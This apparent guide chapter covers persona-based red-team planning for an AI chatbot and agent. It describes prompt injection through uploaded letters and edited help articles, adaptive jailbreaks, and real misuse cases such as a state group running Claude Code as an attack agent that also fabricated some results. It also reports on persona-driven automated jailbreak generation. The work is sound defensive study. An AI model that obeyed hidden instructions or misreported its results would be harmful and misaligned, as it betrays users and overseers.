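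Ratings without a formula are also easy to apply unevenly. In Ladino's worked example, for a code-review tool, two attacks are both rated medium, high and high, but he marks one "test first" and the other "test". In *Workshop*, participants choose three to five approaches with three votes each. They may vote for whatever seems most likely to succeed, most valuable or most interesting, so a tester's favourite technique could easily be chosen just because it is interesting.

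Multiplication gives a rare disaster (1 × 3) the same score as an expected nuisance (3 × 1), so somebody should review every test with a severity of 3 before the team drops it. The ranking also depends heavily on the severity scale. If the company swapped the two upper levels and treated leaked information as worse than a customer's loss, posing as staff would score 9 and the savings test 6. People responsible for customers and legal risk should have as much say in this choice as the testers. *Document Findings* rates technical severity and harm to people separately for a similar reason. The investment advice in its sample report has medium technical severity, but both the harm and the priority for fixing it are high.

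The team also has to choose the order of testing, which needn't match the scores. *Adversarial Ideation* begins with a low-severity test that reveals what the chatbot refuses, because the answers help with later attacks. That suits the former employee, who would learn as he went. The customer wouldn't know what the chatbot refuses, so a tester who had already learned this would be less realistic in her role. The team can run her tests first or give them to someone else. Tests of request volume should come last, since they might get the testers blocked.

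### When the chatbot becomes an agent

Suppose the company replaces the chatbot with an agent, a model that can act through other software. The agent reads documents that customers upload, looks up their accounts and issues refunds of up to $200. Failures now include unwanted actions as well as bad replies, and people who never talk to the agent can attack it.

Like CSET's office assistant, the new agent might follow instructions hidden in what it reads. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this weakness arises because language models have difficulty distinguishing their instructions from other material. A fraudster could therefore put instructions in a letter and send it to the company's customers.

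| Persona | Added route | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudster who never talks to the agent (new) | A document that a customer uploads | The agent takes an action the customer didn't request |
| Current employee with editing rights (new) | The staff articles that the agent reads | An altered article leads to a refund outside the real rules |
| AI agent run by a fraudster (new) | Many conversations, each adapted to the last refusal | It issues a refund without grounds or reveals account details |
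| Former employee | The refund tool | It issues a refund because he claims to be staff |
| Elderly customer | Her own account | It acts on a request she has misunderstood without checking what she wants |

The first row needs two profiles. The fraudster writes the letter, but the elderly customer uploads it, perhaps to ask whether it is genuine. His profile determines what the letter contains, and hers determines what she asks and whether she would notice if something went wrong. The team would not have arrived at this test with either persona alone, so counting what each adds separately would undervalue both.

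Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted material may produce any output. The tester should therefore use dummy accounts and check both what the agent wrote and what it did with the account and the refund tool. A reply that sounds compromised is less serious if another part of the system blocked the refund.

The scores also change. The score for posing as staff rises from 6 to 9 if a false employee number can trigger a payment, and the letter with hidden instructions would probably score 9 too. Dropping every test that scores 4 or less would free ten hours, about enough for one new test that scores 9. The company would have to pay for more time or deploy the agent with less testing than the chatbot received.

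### Should testers assume the strongest attacker?

Many security specialists would object to giving attackers constraints. They would argue that a team should test against someone who knows the system, has plenty of time and adapts to what the defenders do, since a system that survives this attacker should survive weaker ones. If the team tests against a constrained attacker instead, the product may seem safe only because the team underestimated real attackers.

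Research on defences supports the objection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that defences look stronger than they are when researchers test them only against fixed attacks or attackers with little computing power. Its attacks, adapted to each defence, fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences for language models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that some defences for agents stopped most fixed attacks but had attack success rates of up to 50 percent once the attacker could observe results and revise. The scraper in the plan is a fixed attacker, so the chatbot may withstand hundreds of its wordings and still fail against someone who learns from the refusals.

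The plan also has no test that tampers with data. The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the European Central Bank's guide to attack simulations at financial firms, calls for scenarios that together threaten the availability of a service, the integrity of its data and the confidentiality of its information. The nine tests cover only availability and confidentiality. The altered help article would have tested integrity, but the team removed it because the former employee has no login.

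A flaw may also lie where none of the personas would look. Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned the services used by an AI application that processed video and found an outdated component that could let an attacker reach the company's internal systems. The former employee and the customer would not run such a scan, and the scraper only sends questions.

Testing with the strongest attacker doesn't cover everything that less skilled people do, because some of them want different things. An expert has no reason to describe her savings and sincerely ask for help, and she might not count a fund recommendation from the chatbot as a success. The customer needs no skill to cause that failure.

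Profiles also help a team judge how urgent a fault is. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend prioritizing simple techniques because real adversaries are more likely to use them. They cite a study of 100 web pages that may have been designed to deceive a phishing detector. The pages used tricks such as cropped and stretched logos. They also say that no system is completely secure, so the practical aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. To judge whether it has achieved that, a company needs some idea of what its attackers want and what they would spend.

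This reply is weaker for constraints on skill. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that handwritten jailbreaks circulate widely on online forums, so the former employee could soon have an expert's method without being an expert. His lack of a login is a more dependable limit, provided the company did close his account. Persona tests can support a claim that someone with these limits failed in the time allowed, but not that the chatbot is secure.

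### Reserving hours without constraints

A team can do both kinds of testing, as some financial firms already must. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) covers attack simulations on the live systems behind a firm's critical or important functions. The firm chooses at least three scenarios from a set with different threat actors and methods, and active testing lasts at least 12 weeks. At most one of the chosen scenarios may depart from known threats. The ECB calls this one "scenario-X" and allows it to use techniques not yet seen in a real attack. A customer service chatbot may not count as a critical function, but its testers can use the same arrangement.

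The same rules also cover constraints that apply to the testers but not to the attacker. The ECB points out that a real attacker may have months to prepare and can ignore the law. If the testers get stuck, the firm can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so they can try the next stage. The firm must not give them the target itself or switch off security controls, and it records any leg-up it gives.

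For the chatbot, the team could set aside ten of its 40 hours.

| Work | Hours without a reserve | Hours with a reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on savings | 9 | 7 |
| Suspicious phone call | 6 | 5 |
| Mistaken belief about security | 6 | 5 |
| Posing as staff | 6 | 4 |
| Refund rules in many wordings | 3 | 2 |
| From a complaint to the refund rules | 5 | 4 |
| Staff articles by title | 2 | 2 |
| Request volume | 1 | 1 |
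| Embarrassing reply | 2 | 0 |
| Altered help article, with a staff login to a test copy | 0 | 4 |
| Attacks that adapt to each refusal, with full knowledge of the chatbot's instructions | 0 | 4 |
| Search for flaws in the surrounding software | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **40** | **40** |

The staff login works as a leg-up. It lifts the constraint that removed the altered article, and the plan tests tampering after all.

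To make room for the reserve, the team drops the embarrassing-reply test, which scored lowest, and makes other tests less thorough. The savings test, for example, falls from 27 conversations to 21. If a failure occurs in one in ten conversations, the chance of missing it rises from about 6 percent to 11 percent.

Ideas that don't fit any persona also belong in these hours. *Adversarial Ideation* sorts attacks into 17 categories of technique and asks for at least one idea in any category that is empty. In the code-review example, the persona is an opportunist looking for easy wins, but Ladino follows this check and adds an attack on the tool's safety classifier, the component that screens for harmful content. An opportunist probably wouldn't try that. The idea may still be worth testing, but attributing it to the opportunist would give him expert skills just to fill a gap in the worksheet.

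Four hours of adaptive attacks fall far short of what the strongest attacker could do. Breaking the refusals in that time would be a serious finding, but failing to break them would tell the company little about what a specialist could do in a month. The team should report these results separately from the persona tests. A larger reserve of testing time would make sense for the agent, since it can pay out money.

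### When to stop adding personas

The main drawback of adding a persona is that its tests take time from the others. If the 30 hours for persona tests were split equally among 15 tests, each would get two hours, or six conversations, and the team would be more likely than not to miss a failure that occurs in one conversation out of ten.

A team can therefore stop when the next persona adds no test that deserves hours. Suppose it considers three more for the original chatbot:

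- A journalist looking for an embarrassing quotation adds nothing, since the former employee has already suggested that test and the team has dropped it.
- An opportunist who copies tricks from a forum adds one test, in which known jailbreaks might produce an offensive reply. It scores 3 × 1 = 3 and is worth an hour only if a script can run it.
- A fraudster who wants to know how the company checks callers' identities, so that he can impersonate customers, adds a test that scores 3 × 3 = 9. He should join the plan.

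The European rules require at least three scenarios for large exercises, but this legal minimum does not indicate how many personas a chatbot needs. Running a greater variety of tests also does not guarantee more successful attacks, and experiments are needed to find out whether it produces them.

The count can also make a persona look redundant when it isn't. An elderly customer who writes in Polish would ask about her savings just as the English speaker does, so she adds no new row to the table. If the chatbot's safeguards are weaker in Polish, she will find failures that the English speaker doesn't. If the team has reason to expect such a difference, it should give her her own row.

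The team also has to reconsider the list whenever the system changes. The original chatbot couldn't read letters, so a fraudster who hides instructions in one would have added no tests.

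## Basing profiles on evidence about real attackers

In the profiles in the chatbot's test plan, the former employee spends about four evenings on his attack and types every message himself. The team invented both limits, and invented limits can make testers stop too early. Court records and reports from AI companies can replace some of these guesses, although both sources have gaps.

### Assumption personas

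An assumption persona is based on its creators' beliefs rather than on data they have collected. Examples include a profile that a tester writes in 15 minutes and the typical persona non grata, which *Identifying Implicit Vulnerabilities through Personas as Goal Models* (Faily, Iacob and colleagues, 2020) describes as built on assumptions about attackers.

Such a persona can still be a useful first draft. Atzeni and colleagues point out that it shows what a team already believes, which helps the team decide what data to look for.

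Because data from attackers themselves is scarce, Atzeni and colleagues used public information about known offenders, which others had collected for different purposes, such as sentencing.

### From 23 facts to one characteristic

Atzeni and colleagues wrote their six personas for the webinos project in five steps, beginning with the choice of sources. They wanted personas that matched OWASP's types of human attacker, resembled people convicted of common online crimes, and made sense for webinos. They gathered court judgments, pleas and sentences from the web, then added OWASP's material and anecdotes from the project's security experts.

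Next, they went through the sources sentence by sentence and noted what each sentence implied about an attacker. They collected between 20 and 50 of these notes, which they called factoids, for each persona. Irwin, the software developer who steals intellectual property, had 23. One was based on a professor's memory of a bright, ambitious and driven student who was also an excellent competitive ballroom dancer. The researchers left out the dancing but kept another man's quiet sense of humour, though neither detail would help a tester.

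In the third step, the researchers wrote each factoid on a sticky note and moved the notes around a whiteboard until stable groups appeared. Under this method, two or three people do the grouping together so that one analyst's idea of the attacker doesn't decide the result. Notes that fit nowhere go into a group called "Unknown". The notes about Irwin formed ten groups, including one on how far he could exploit his colleagues' careless habits and another on how much he respects agreements and contracts.

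In the fourth step, each group became a characteristic, which is a claim about the persona that the team has to defend. The group about contracts became "Irwin does not respect contracts".

The format for defending a claim comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Atzeni and colleagues' slides illustrate it with the claim that Anne now has red hair. The grounds are that Anne is one of Jack's sisters. The warrant, which connects the grounds to the claim, is that Jack's sisters can be taken to have red hair. The backing for the warrant is that all of his sisters anyone has seen had red hair. A qualifier, "presumably", shows how certain the claim is. A rebuttal is a fact that would defeat the claim, such as Anne having dyed her hair.

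For Irwin, the factoids about contracts served as evidence in an argument of this kind. The researchers chose qualifiers such as "always" and "presumably" according to how often a pattern appeared, how realistic it was and how reliable the source was. A rebuttal might be a convicted developer who honoured every agreement until his employer cheated him of a bonus. The researchers would then have to weaken the claim or limit it to people with a grievance.

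Finally, the researchers wrote Irwin's story and added a photograph. They could invent some details, but only within the limits set by the characteristics. They stored the links between claims and evidence in a software tool, CAIRIS, so a reader who doubted a sentence could trace it to its source.

A single characteristic can change a test. The former project manager won't do anything that would reveal a breach of her severance agreement. Irwin would sign the same agreement and ignore it, so a tester playing him could use Irwin's real name if that made the attack more persuasive.

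The method lets readers trace a claim to its source, but that source may not be typical of attackers. Twenty-three factoids may come from very few people, and a habit shared by two convicted developers is weak evidence about other such developers.

### The webinos workshop

Atzeni and colleagues tried the personas at a two-day workshop with mobile developers, security specialists and usability experts from the project. The group first reviewed personas of ordinary webinos users. When someone questioned a persona's behaviour, the researchers showed the argument behind it. On the second day, the group reviewed the attacker personas the same way, and the researchers report that participants related to them just as easily.

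When the group then drew its attack trees, the personas helped participants rule out steps as well as suggest them. According to the researchers, this made the attacks more believable to people outside security. No comparison group drew the trees without personas, so the workshop can't show whether the personas led to better trees.

None of the six personas was a professional hacker sponsored by a government or organized crime. Atzeni and colleagues regarded these attackers as rare but possibly very dangerous, and left them out because accurate information about them was not generally available. That was better than inventing a persona, but it meant that the available data determined which attackers the project covered. A red team in the same position could record which actors it left out and use its hours without constraints to test for them.

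### Court judgments as evidence

Ilesanmi, Faily and colleagues (2024) examine court judgments more closely in *Enhancing the construction of attacker personas in cybersecurity software designs*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They take six measures from an earlier method for profiling cybercriminals and check whether judgments contain the information to fill them in. The measures are the attack's signature, method and severity, and the attacker's motivation, capability and demographics.

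One of their cases is Gary McKinnon, an unemployed systems administrator accused of entering 97 US government computers from his home in Britain between February 2001 and March 2002. He used ready-made software and looked for blank passwords. The United States alleged that he deleted files, that a network of more than 2,000 army computers shut down for 24 hours, and that the damage cost $700,000. McKinnon said he was looking for evidence that the government was hiding technology from UFOs.

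The judgment and commentary on it supply an entry for every measure, but the entry for motivation would mislead a red team. The profiling method infers motivation from an attack's complexity, so McKinnon scores low because his tools were simple. But the alleged attacks went on for more than a year, so a tester who read "low motivation" as "gives up easily" would play someone quite unlike him.

Judgments are particularly useful for motive, because criminal courts have to consider what a defendant intended. They are less reliable for other fields. Ilesanmi and colleagues discuss the American judge Jerome Frank's argument that facts can become distorted when people collect, present or interpret them, and that judges' biases affect which facts they emphasize. They reply that juries and appeals limit both problems, but concede that a judge decides one case at a time and doesn't look for trends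 across offenders.

The $700,000 figure in McKinnon's case is an allegation rather than a finding, because the court was considering whether to extradite him. A profile that uses the figure should label it as an allegation.

### What threat reports supply for each field

AI companies now publish accounts of people they have caught misusing their models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025. Some of these accounts cover the state-backed attackers missing from webinos.

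Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. In September 2025, Anthropic found the group using Claude Code, an AI agent for programming, to break into computer networks. The group targeted about 30 organizations and got into a handful of them.

| Field | Evidence about GTG-1002 | What a tester would still have to assume |
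|---|---|---|
| Archetype | State-sponsored group that probably passed its access on to other teams | How many people took part and what each knew |
| Goal | Intelligence from technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies | Which information would have satisfied it |
| Motive | Only what its state sponsorship suggests | How many refusals it would have tolerated |
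| Knowledge | Claimed to be security firms' staff testing defences; divided the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate | What it knew about Anthropic's monitoring |
| Capabilities | Mostly public tools, connected by its own software; Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work | Whether it could have done the same with another model |
| Constraints | Claude exaggerated or invented some results, so people had to check them | Whether fear of detection slowed it down |

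The knowledge entry leads most directly to a test. The operators' behaviour suggests they expected Claude to judge each task separately. A tester can therefore check whether a system recognizes a harmful purpose spread over many routine requests.

Toulmin's format helps a team decide how far to generalize from this case. The claim might be that a professional attacker will pose as a security tester, and the grounds are that GTG-1002 did. The warrant is that attackers reuse pretexts that have worked. "Presumably" is the strongest qualifier one case can support. One rebuttal is that Anthropic added the pattern to its controls after the attack, and other groups may have switched to another story.

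Reports on fraud give more detail about how attackers write. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes "False Witness", a group that posed as lawyers who could recover money for victims of earlier scams. Its members mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets, sometimes asking for replies in "American English" or in a lawyer's style. Thousands of honest customers also ask for translations, so a tester who only imagined a fraudster might overlook such requests and go straight to jailbreaks.

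OpenAI warns that its main evidence about scam groups is what the scammers typed. In another case, a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men, the scammers' messages suggested they were making thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI couldn't verify. Scammers may exaggerate to their bosses, so the red team should treat such figures as unverified claims.

### The attackers nobody caught

Threat reports and criminal cases describe attackers who were detected. Investigators traced McKinnon fairly easily, and he said that a professional wouldn't have used his own or his partner's email address to download hacking software. More careful people are less likely to end up in court, so a persona based on court records will probably make too many mistakes.

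Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, presents its cases as the most notable and novel the company has found, not as typical misuse. A team that based all its personas on them would prepare for unusual attackers and might neglect common ones.

A larger sample gives a better idea of what is common. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 used it to move from one computer to another inside a network they had entered. GTG-1002 used Claude to move through networks in this way, so it is a poor model for the average attacker.

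Even this sample leaves out people who used other companies' models or escaped detection. It also leaves out banned accounts whose activity was too sparse to classify. Those accounts probably include opportunists who tried one trick and left, so the sample may make attackers look more persistent than they are.

The analysis also suggests that a capabilities entry should describe how the attacker connects the steps of an attack. The median account used 16 techniques and GTG-1002 used 30, but several accounts that Anthropic rated low-risk used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because its software let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another. Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of Anthropic's risk score (*r* = 0.28), accounting for about 8 percent of the variation. The score, however, measures how concerning a case is rather than how much harm it did.

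Combining sources that miss different things reduces the bias. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Gemini, Google's AI model, and on the work of Mandiant, Google's specialists in responding to break-ins. An investigation that starts from a victim can uncover an attacker whose AI account nobody noticed. Evidence from victims can also correct a profile of the people attacked. In the False Witness case, the FBI warned that the scam targeted vulnerable people, particularly the elderly.

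Neither kind of source covers users who mean no harm. The woman with the letter from a court, for example, has broken no law or company rule, so a team would need complaints, support records or interviews to build her profile. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) suggests starting from an organization's existing user research, such as its marketing personas.

### Constraints that expire

Evidence about attackers also goes out of date, and AI has made this happen faster for some constraints. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that the attackers it had disrupted were not building new workflows around AI. A team that applied this constraint to all its personas would have ruled out attackers like GTG-1002, which had built its whole operation around an AI agent and which Anthropic had detected about three weeks before the report appeared. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that this way of working had spread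 to every class of attacker it investigated.

Skill was one of the first constraints on attackers to weaken. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking political activist used Claude to attack European parties, media and think tanks. The activist got into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, some of which included people's political opinions. The activist used stolen access keys to run the AI, so a small budget was no obstacle either.

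An attacker's free time has also become a less reliable limit on what they can do, because someone who is free only in the evenings can now leave an agent running all day. In one sequence from the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Another group, which included two Chinese undergraduates, had AI agents searching for software flaws while their owners were away.

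Anthropic's investigators estimate that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The students weren't beginners, however, since one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive operations at another. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of their study to 56 percent in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

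A team can address this by giving each constraint a review date or an event that triggers a review. The table lists these for some constraints in the earlier profiles.

| Constraint | Could AI remove it? | When to review it |
|---|---|---|
| Former employee types every message himself | Yes, an agent could write and send them | Before each round of testing |
| Scraper cannot adapt to replies | Yes, by replacing the script with an agent | Now, by adding an AI agent as a separate persona |
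| Project manager works only in the evenings | Partly, since an agent can work while she is busy | When agents become cheaper or easier to use |
| Project manager fears breaking her severance agreement | No | When the agreement ends |
| Former employee has no login | Not directly, though AI may help him steal one | When the company changes how it closes accounts |

Constraints that come from the AI itself can also stop applying. GTG-1002 had to check Claude's results because some were false. If a later model makes fewer mistakes, an attacker can check less and move faster.

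### Stereotypes and identity

A profile based on real cases can still contain stereotypes. The judgment in McKinnon's case mentions his Asperger syndrome because he argued that it might have contributed to his actions. A team that copied the diagnosis into a hacker persona would turn one defendant's argument into a claim about autistic people. The diagnosis also wouldn't help a tester the way a detail like "looks for blank passwords" would.

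Nationality needs similar care. Threat reports often name the country an attack came from, which matters to the police and the companies under attack. A tester will find "supervisors write in Chinese, staff write in Indonesian, and a chatbot translates between them" more useful than "Cambodian scammer", because it describes behavior the tester can act on and is closer to what OpenAI observed.

The 2026 version of *PersonaTeaming* identifies a further danger in personas of ordinary users, which its software defines partly by race, religion, political views and wealth. If a minority persona often elicits harmful replies, a careless report could present that group as good at attacking AI. The paper distinguishes between auditing a vulnerability and "weaponizing an identity". The test is meant to show whether the model protects everyone equally well, for example whether it refuses a dangerous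 request just as reliably when a non-native English speaker makes it. If it doesn't, the fault is in the model. The person's identity is a test condition and doesn't belong in the threat model.

The paper recommends that reports state this purpose and also name the personas that failed to draw out harmful replies. Without the failures, readers see only a ranking of which identities make the best attackers.

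It announces five guidelines for writing such personas but lists three:

1. Describe a person's situation and not what their group is supposedly like. "Works a night shift" or "distrusts institutions after a specific experience" gives a reason for behaviour that a demographic label doesn't.
2. Involve people with relevant experience where the stakes are highest. Someone from the community should review the persona, or preferably help write it.
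3. Check the whole set of personas from time to time, including how it depicts people and whom it leaves out.

The first guideline applies equally to attackers, but the second is hard to follow for them.

When PersonaTeaming's software rewrites a request, it can change what the person asks for as well as how they ask. If the stay-at-home mother gets a harmful reply and the yoga instructor doesn't, the difference may come from the requests. To test whether the model protects both women equally, a tester would need the academic researcher's method of changing one demographic detail at a time.

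## What experiments show about persona-based planning

Even a well-supported attacker profile is useful only if it changes what a team tests. In the largest experiment on this question, participants listed threats to a system but did not attack it. Researchers later gave personas to language models, which can write thousands of attacks, and watched 11 professional red-teamers use the resulting software.

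### Personas compared with a checklist and a card deck

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) compared three methods that software teams use to find threats during design. More than 250 people took part, from beginners in software and security to professionals, according to the university's slides. Each team learned one method and applied it to either an aircraft maintenance application or a drone, then learned another method and applied it to the other system.

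In STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, a team starts by dividing the system into parts, then checks each part for six kinds of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Security Cards, from the University of Washington, are a physical deck for brainstorming about an attack's effects on people and about attackers' motives, resources and methods. The persona non grata method starts with the attackers.

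The researchers counted how many of the threat types professionals had identified were also found by each team. *Threat Modeling* (Shevchenko, Frye and Woody, 2018), an SEI evaluation of 12 methods, adds ratings for false positives, which are reported threats that aren't real. The rating for STRIDE comes from a different source than the other two, so the table's last column is only a rough comparison.

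| Method | Teams in the charted results | Threat types found | Agreement between teams | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 13 | Misses a moderately high share | Low | Moderately few |
| Security Cards | 23 | Almost all, taking the teams together | Low | Many |
| Persona non grata | 17 | Only a certain subset | Highest | Few |

None of the three methods led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. *Hybrid Threat Modeling Method* (Mead, Shull and colleagues, 2020), a technical note on the same research, adds that no method included every threat the study identified.

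### Why consistent results can mean poor coverage

The SEI researchers wanted to know how likely a team is to report a threat that its method can find. Different teams using personas tended to report the same threats. This consistency would help an organization that can afford only one planning team, since its results would depend less on who was on the team.

However, a second persona team adds little. Suppose a system has ten types of threat and every team reports four. If all the persona teams report the same four, five teams still cover only four. If each Security Cards team reports four at random, the chance that all five teams miss a particular type is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent, so together they cover about nine of the ten. The Security Cards teams would also report more false alarms for someone to check.

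A red team therefore can't treat agreement between its members' personas as a sign of good coverage. It needs an independent list of threats to compare the personas with before it can claim that they cover a system. The SEI researchers had such a list, but few teams testing a new AI product will have one.

The false positive counts are also hard to interpret. They include anything a team reported that wasn't on the professionals' list, and the slides acknowledge that such an item might have been merely unusual rather than a mistake. This measure therefore counts against a method that turns up neglected threats, even though a red team worried about its blind spots may prefer that method to one that leads people to the professionals' own ideas.

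People from the same pool found a wider range of threats with Security Cards than with personas. This suggests that the narrow results came from starting with a few characters rather than from the participants' limited knowledge. However, Shevchenko and colleagues evaluated 12 methods and rated only persona non grata and Security Cards as both easy to learn and easy to use.

The comparison provides little evidence for or against Ladino's claim that a written profile leads testers to attacks they would not otherwise try. Every team used one of the methods, so the results don't show what participants would have found unaided. Participants also only had to name threats, whereas a red team has to carry out an attack against a system that responds.

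The SEI researchers concluded that personas and cards should complement each other, and built their hybrid method on that idea. Shevchenko and colleagues report that a study of the method was inconclusive.

### The drone personas of 108 students

If one team's personas cover too little, one remedy is to collect personas from many people. The SEI researchers tried this with 108 students in two introductory information security courses, who worked in teams of three or four to write personae non gratae for a drone system. *Crowd Sourcing the Creation of Personae Non Gratae for Requirements-Phase Threat Modeling* (Spears, Mead, Shull et al., 2017) presents the exercise as a proof of concept for using machine learning and diagrams to merge many overlapping personas into one set.

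The researchers first looked for concepts specific to drones, then identified the targets and drew the means of attack around them. They merged individual threats into new personas and checked the personas for redundancy.

One diagram in the slides shows threats to the lead drone in a group. The attackers are a vengeful engineer, a greedy and bored pilot, a deceitful follower of drones, a famous hacker who wants recognition and an angry activist. Their plans all amount to either taking over the drone or disabling it. Some overlap is inevitable because the diagram groups threats by target, but it shows how five different motives can lead to about two kinds of test. Merging can remove such duplicates but can't add a threat that none of the students imagined.

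The study covered one system, and its participants were not necessarily IT professionals. The researchers presented a single merged example and did not evaluate it quantitatively. All the students wrote personas, so the exercise can't show whether personas gave them better ideas than another method would have.

Some evidence suggests that thinking about particular people changes which threats planners consider. Sim, Hugenberg and colleagues (2023) taught computer security students to focus on marginalized and vulnerable groups when modelling threats, and found them more likely to consider unique threats and vulnerabilities. These groups were the potential victims, so the result is more direct evidence for profiling users than for profiling attackers. *From Persona Non Grata to Persona Imperitus* also suggests that combining user-centred design with attacker personas makes a threat assessment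 more comprehensive.

### How PersonaTeaming gives personas to a language model

With language models, researchers can test personas on far more attacks than people could write. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) added personas to RainbowPlus, a program that automatically rewrites test prompts. RainbowPlus starts with seed prompts, which in this study were harmful requests from a public collection called HarmBench. A language model rewrites each seed to fit a category of risk and a style of attack, such as deliberate misspelling. Deng and colleagues also told the model to make each rewrite reflect how a particular person would think and communicate.

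They wrote four personas themselves. A political strategist and a historian who challenges accepted accounts of the past represented expert red-teamers, while a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor represented ordinary users. In other runs, the software generated its own personas in three steps:

1. A language model invents a persona, either an expert or an ordinary user, to suit the current seed prompt.
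2. The model scores the new persona and the current one from 0 to 1 for how well each suits the prompt, considering background, behaviour, skills and whether the persona offers a fresh approach.
3. The software keeps the persona with the higher score and, if they tie, chooses the new one.

Each run had 200 rounds of ten rewrites, or 2,000 prompts per condition. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote the prompts, answered them as the target and judged whether its own answers were unsafe.

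### Measuring success and variety

The main measure is the attack success rate, the number of unsafe replies divided by the number of attempts. Deng and colleagues also measured the share of rounds with at least one success. In ten rounds of ten attempts each, ten successes give an attack success rate of 10 percent whether they all fall in one round or one falls in each, but the share of rounds with a success is 10 percent in the first case and 100 percent in the second. Successes spread across rounds are less likely to be variations on one idea.

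The researchers measured prompt diversity as 1 − Self-BLEU. Self-BLEU measures how many words the prompts share, so a higher diversity score means less repetition. The score reflects vocabulary more than strategy. A tester who asked the financial company's chatbot for ten different secrets would score badly if every request used the same polite sentence, and would do better by asking for a single refund rule in ten different wordings.

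A second measure of variety uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For each successful prompt *pᵢ* with seed *sᵢ*, the researchers calculate the change

*vᵢ* = Em(*pᵢ*) − Em(*sᵢ*)

and then take the average distance between these changes over all pairs of successful prompts. This measure can mislead too. If the software turned every seed into the same prompt, *vᵢ* − *vⱼ* would equal Em(*sⱼ*) − Em(*sᵢ*). The score would then reflect the variety of the original seeds, even though the attacks were identical.

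### Results on GPT-4o

The table shows results for GPT-4o from 2025 alongside averages over six target models from the 2026 version of *PersonaTeaming*.

| Condition | Success, GPT-4o | Diversity, GPT-4o | Success, six models | Diversity, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.153 | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.210 | 0.553 |
| Historian | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.257 | 0.580 |
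| Stay-at-home mother | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.143 | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.133 | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.223 | 0.632 |
| Generated ordinary users | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.160 | 0.670 |
| Generated experts, without risk categories or attack styles | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.190 | 0.510 |
| Generated users, without risk categories or attack styles | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.142 | 0.535 |

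On GPT-4o, the historian persona raised the success rate from 0.11 to 0.28, but prompt diversity fell from 0.61 to 0.51. Deng and colleagues say expert personas lower diversity because details from one character recur throughout the prompts. Generated experts avoided this trade-off because the software changed characters. They doubled the success rate and kept diversity at 0.62.

The generated experts look less effective when measured by the share of rounds with at least one success, which was 47 percent with them and 44 percent without personas. Since each round had ten attempts, a successful round contained about 4.9 successes with generated experts and 2.5 without. Most of the gain therefore came from succeeding more often within successful rounds, and only a little from succeeding in more rounds. The historian succeeded at least once in 78 percent of rounds.

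Deng and colleagues write that every persona added to RainbowPlus improved both measures of success, but their own results show an exception. The yoga instructor persona succeeded in only 40 percent of rounds.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. With 2,000 independent prompts in each condition, differences of about 0.01 would be common even if the personas had no effect. The uncertainty is larger than this because rewrites in the same round share a starting point and tend to succeed or fail together. The ordinary users' lead of 0.02 over the baseline could be chance, but the historian's lead of 0.17 is too large to be.

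### What made the historian successful

Prompts written with the historian persona tended to set requests in the past, for example in the 1920s. RainbowPlus already had an attack style based on historical scenarios, and historical words were prominent in its successful prompts even without a persona. The historian persona may therefore have succeeded mainly by applying a known technique more often. Instructing the software to use that technique in every prompt might have worked as well without a persona.

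Deng and colleagues argue that the persona produced a wider range of variations than the attack style alone. Their comparison doesn't settle this, because the baseline alternated between many styles. A fairer test would compare the historian persona with a baseline that used only historical scenarios.

The 2026 version of *PersonaTeaming* proposes more generally that motives and goals make attacks succeed, while demographic and everyday details make them more varied. If this explanation is right, it supports the earlier advice to give a profile a specific goal and leave out an irrelevant age. But the expert personas also listed skills such as psychological manipulation and selective use of evidence, and those skills could have caused the improvement. The mother persona, whose profile is full of everyday details, also lowered average diversity below the baseline. Researchers would have to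 remove details one at a time to find out which ones matter.

Personas also worked better when combined with lists of risk categories and attack styles. When the software used generated experts without these lists, average success fell from 0.223 to 0.190 and diversity from 0.632 to 0.510. In two of the runs with generated ordinary users, against Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, diversity was about 0.1, meaning the prompts kept repeating nearly the same words despite the supply of new characters. The results suggest that red teams that use software to write attacks should keep their checklists when they add personas.

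### Six target models

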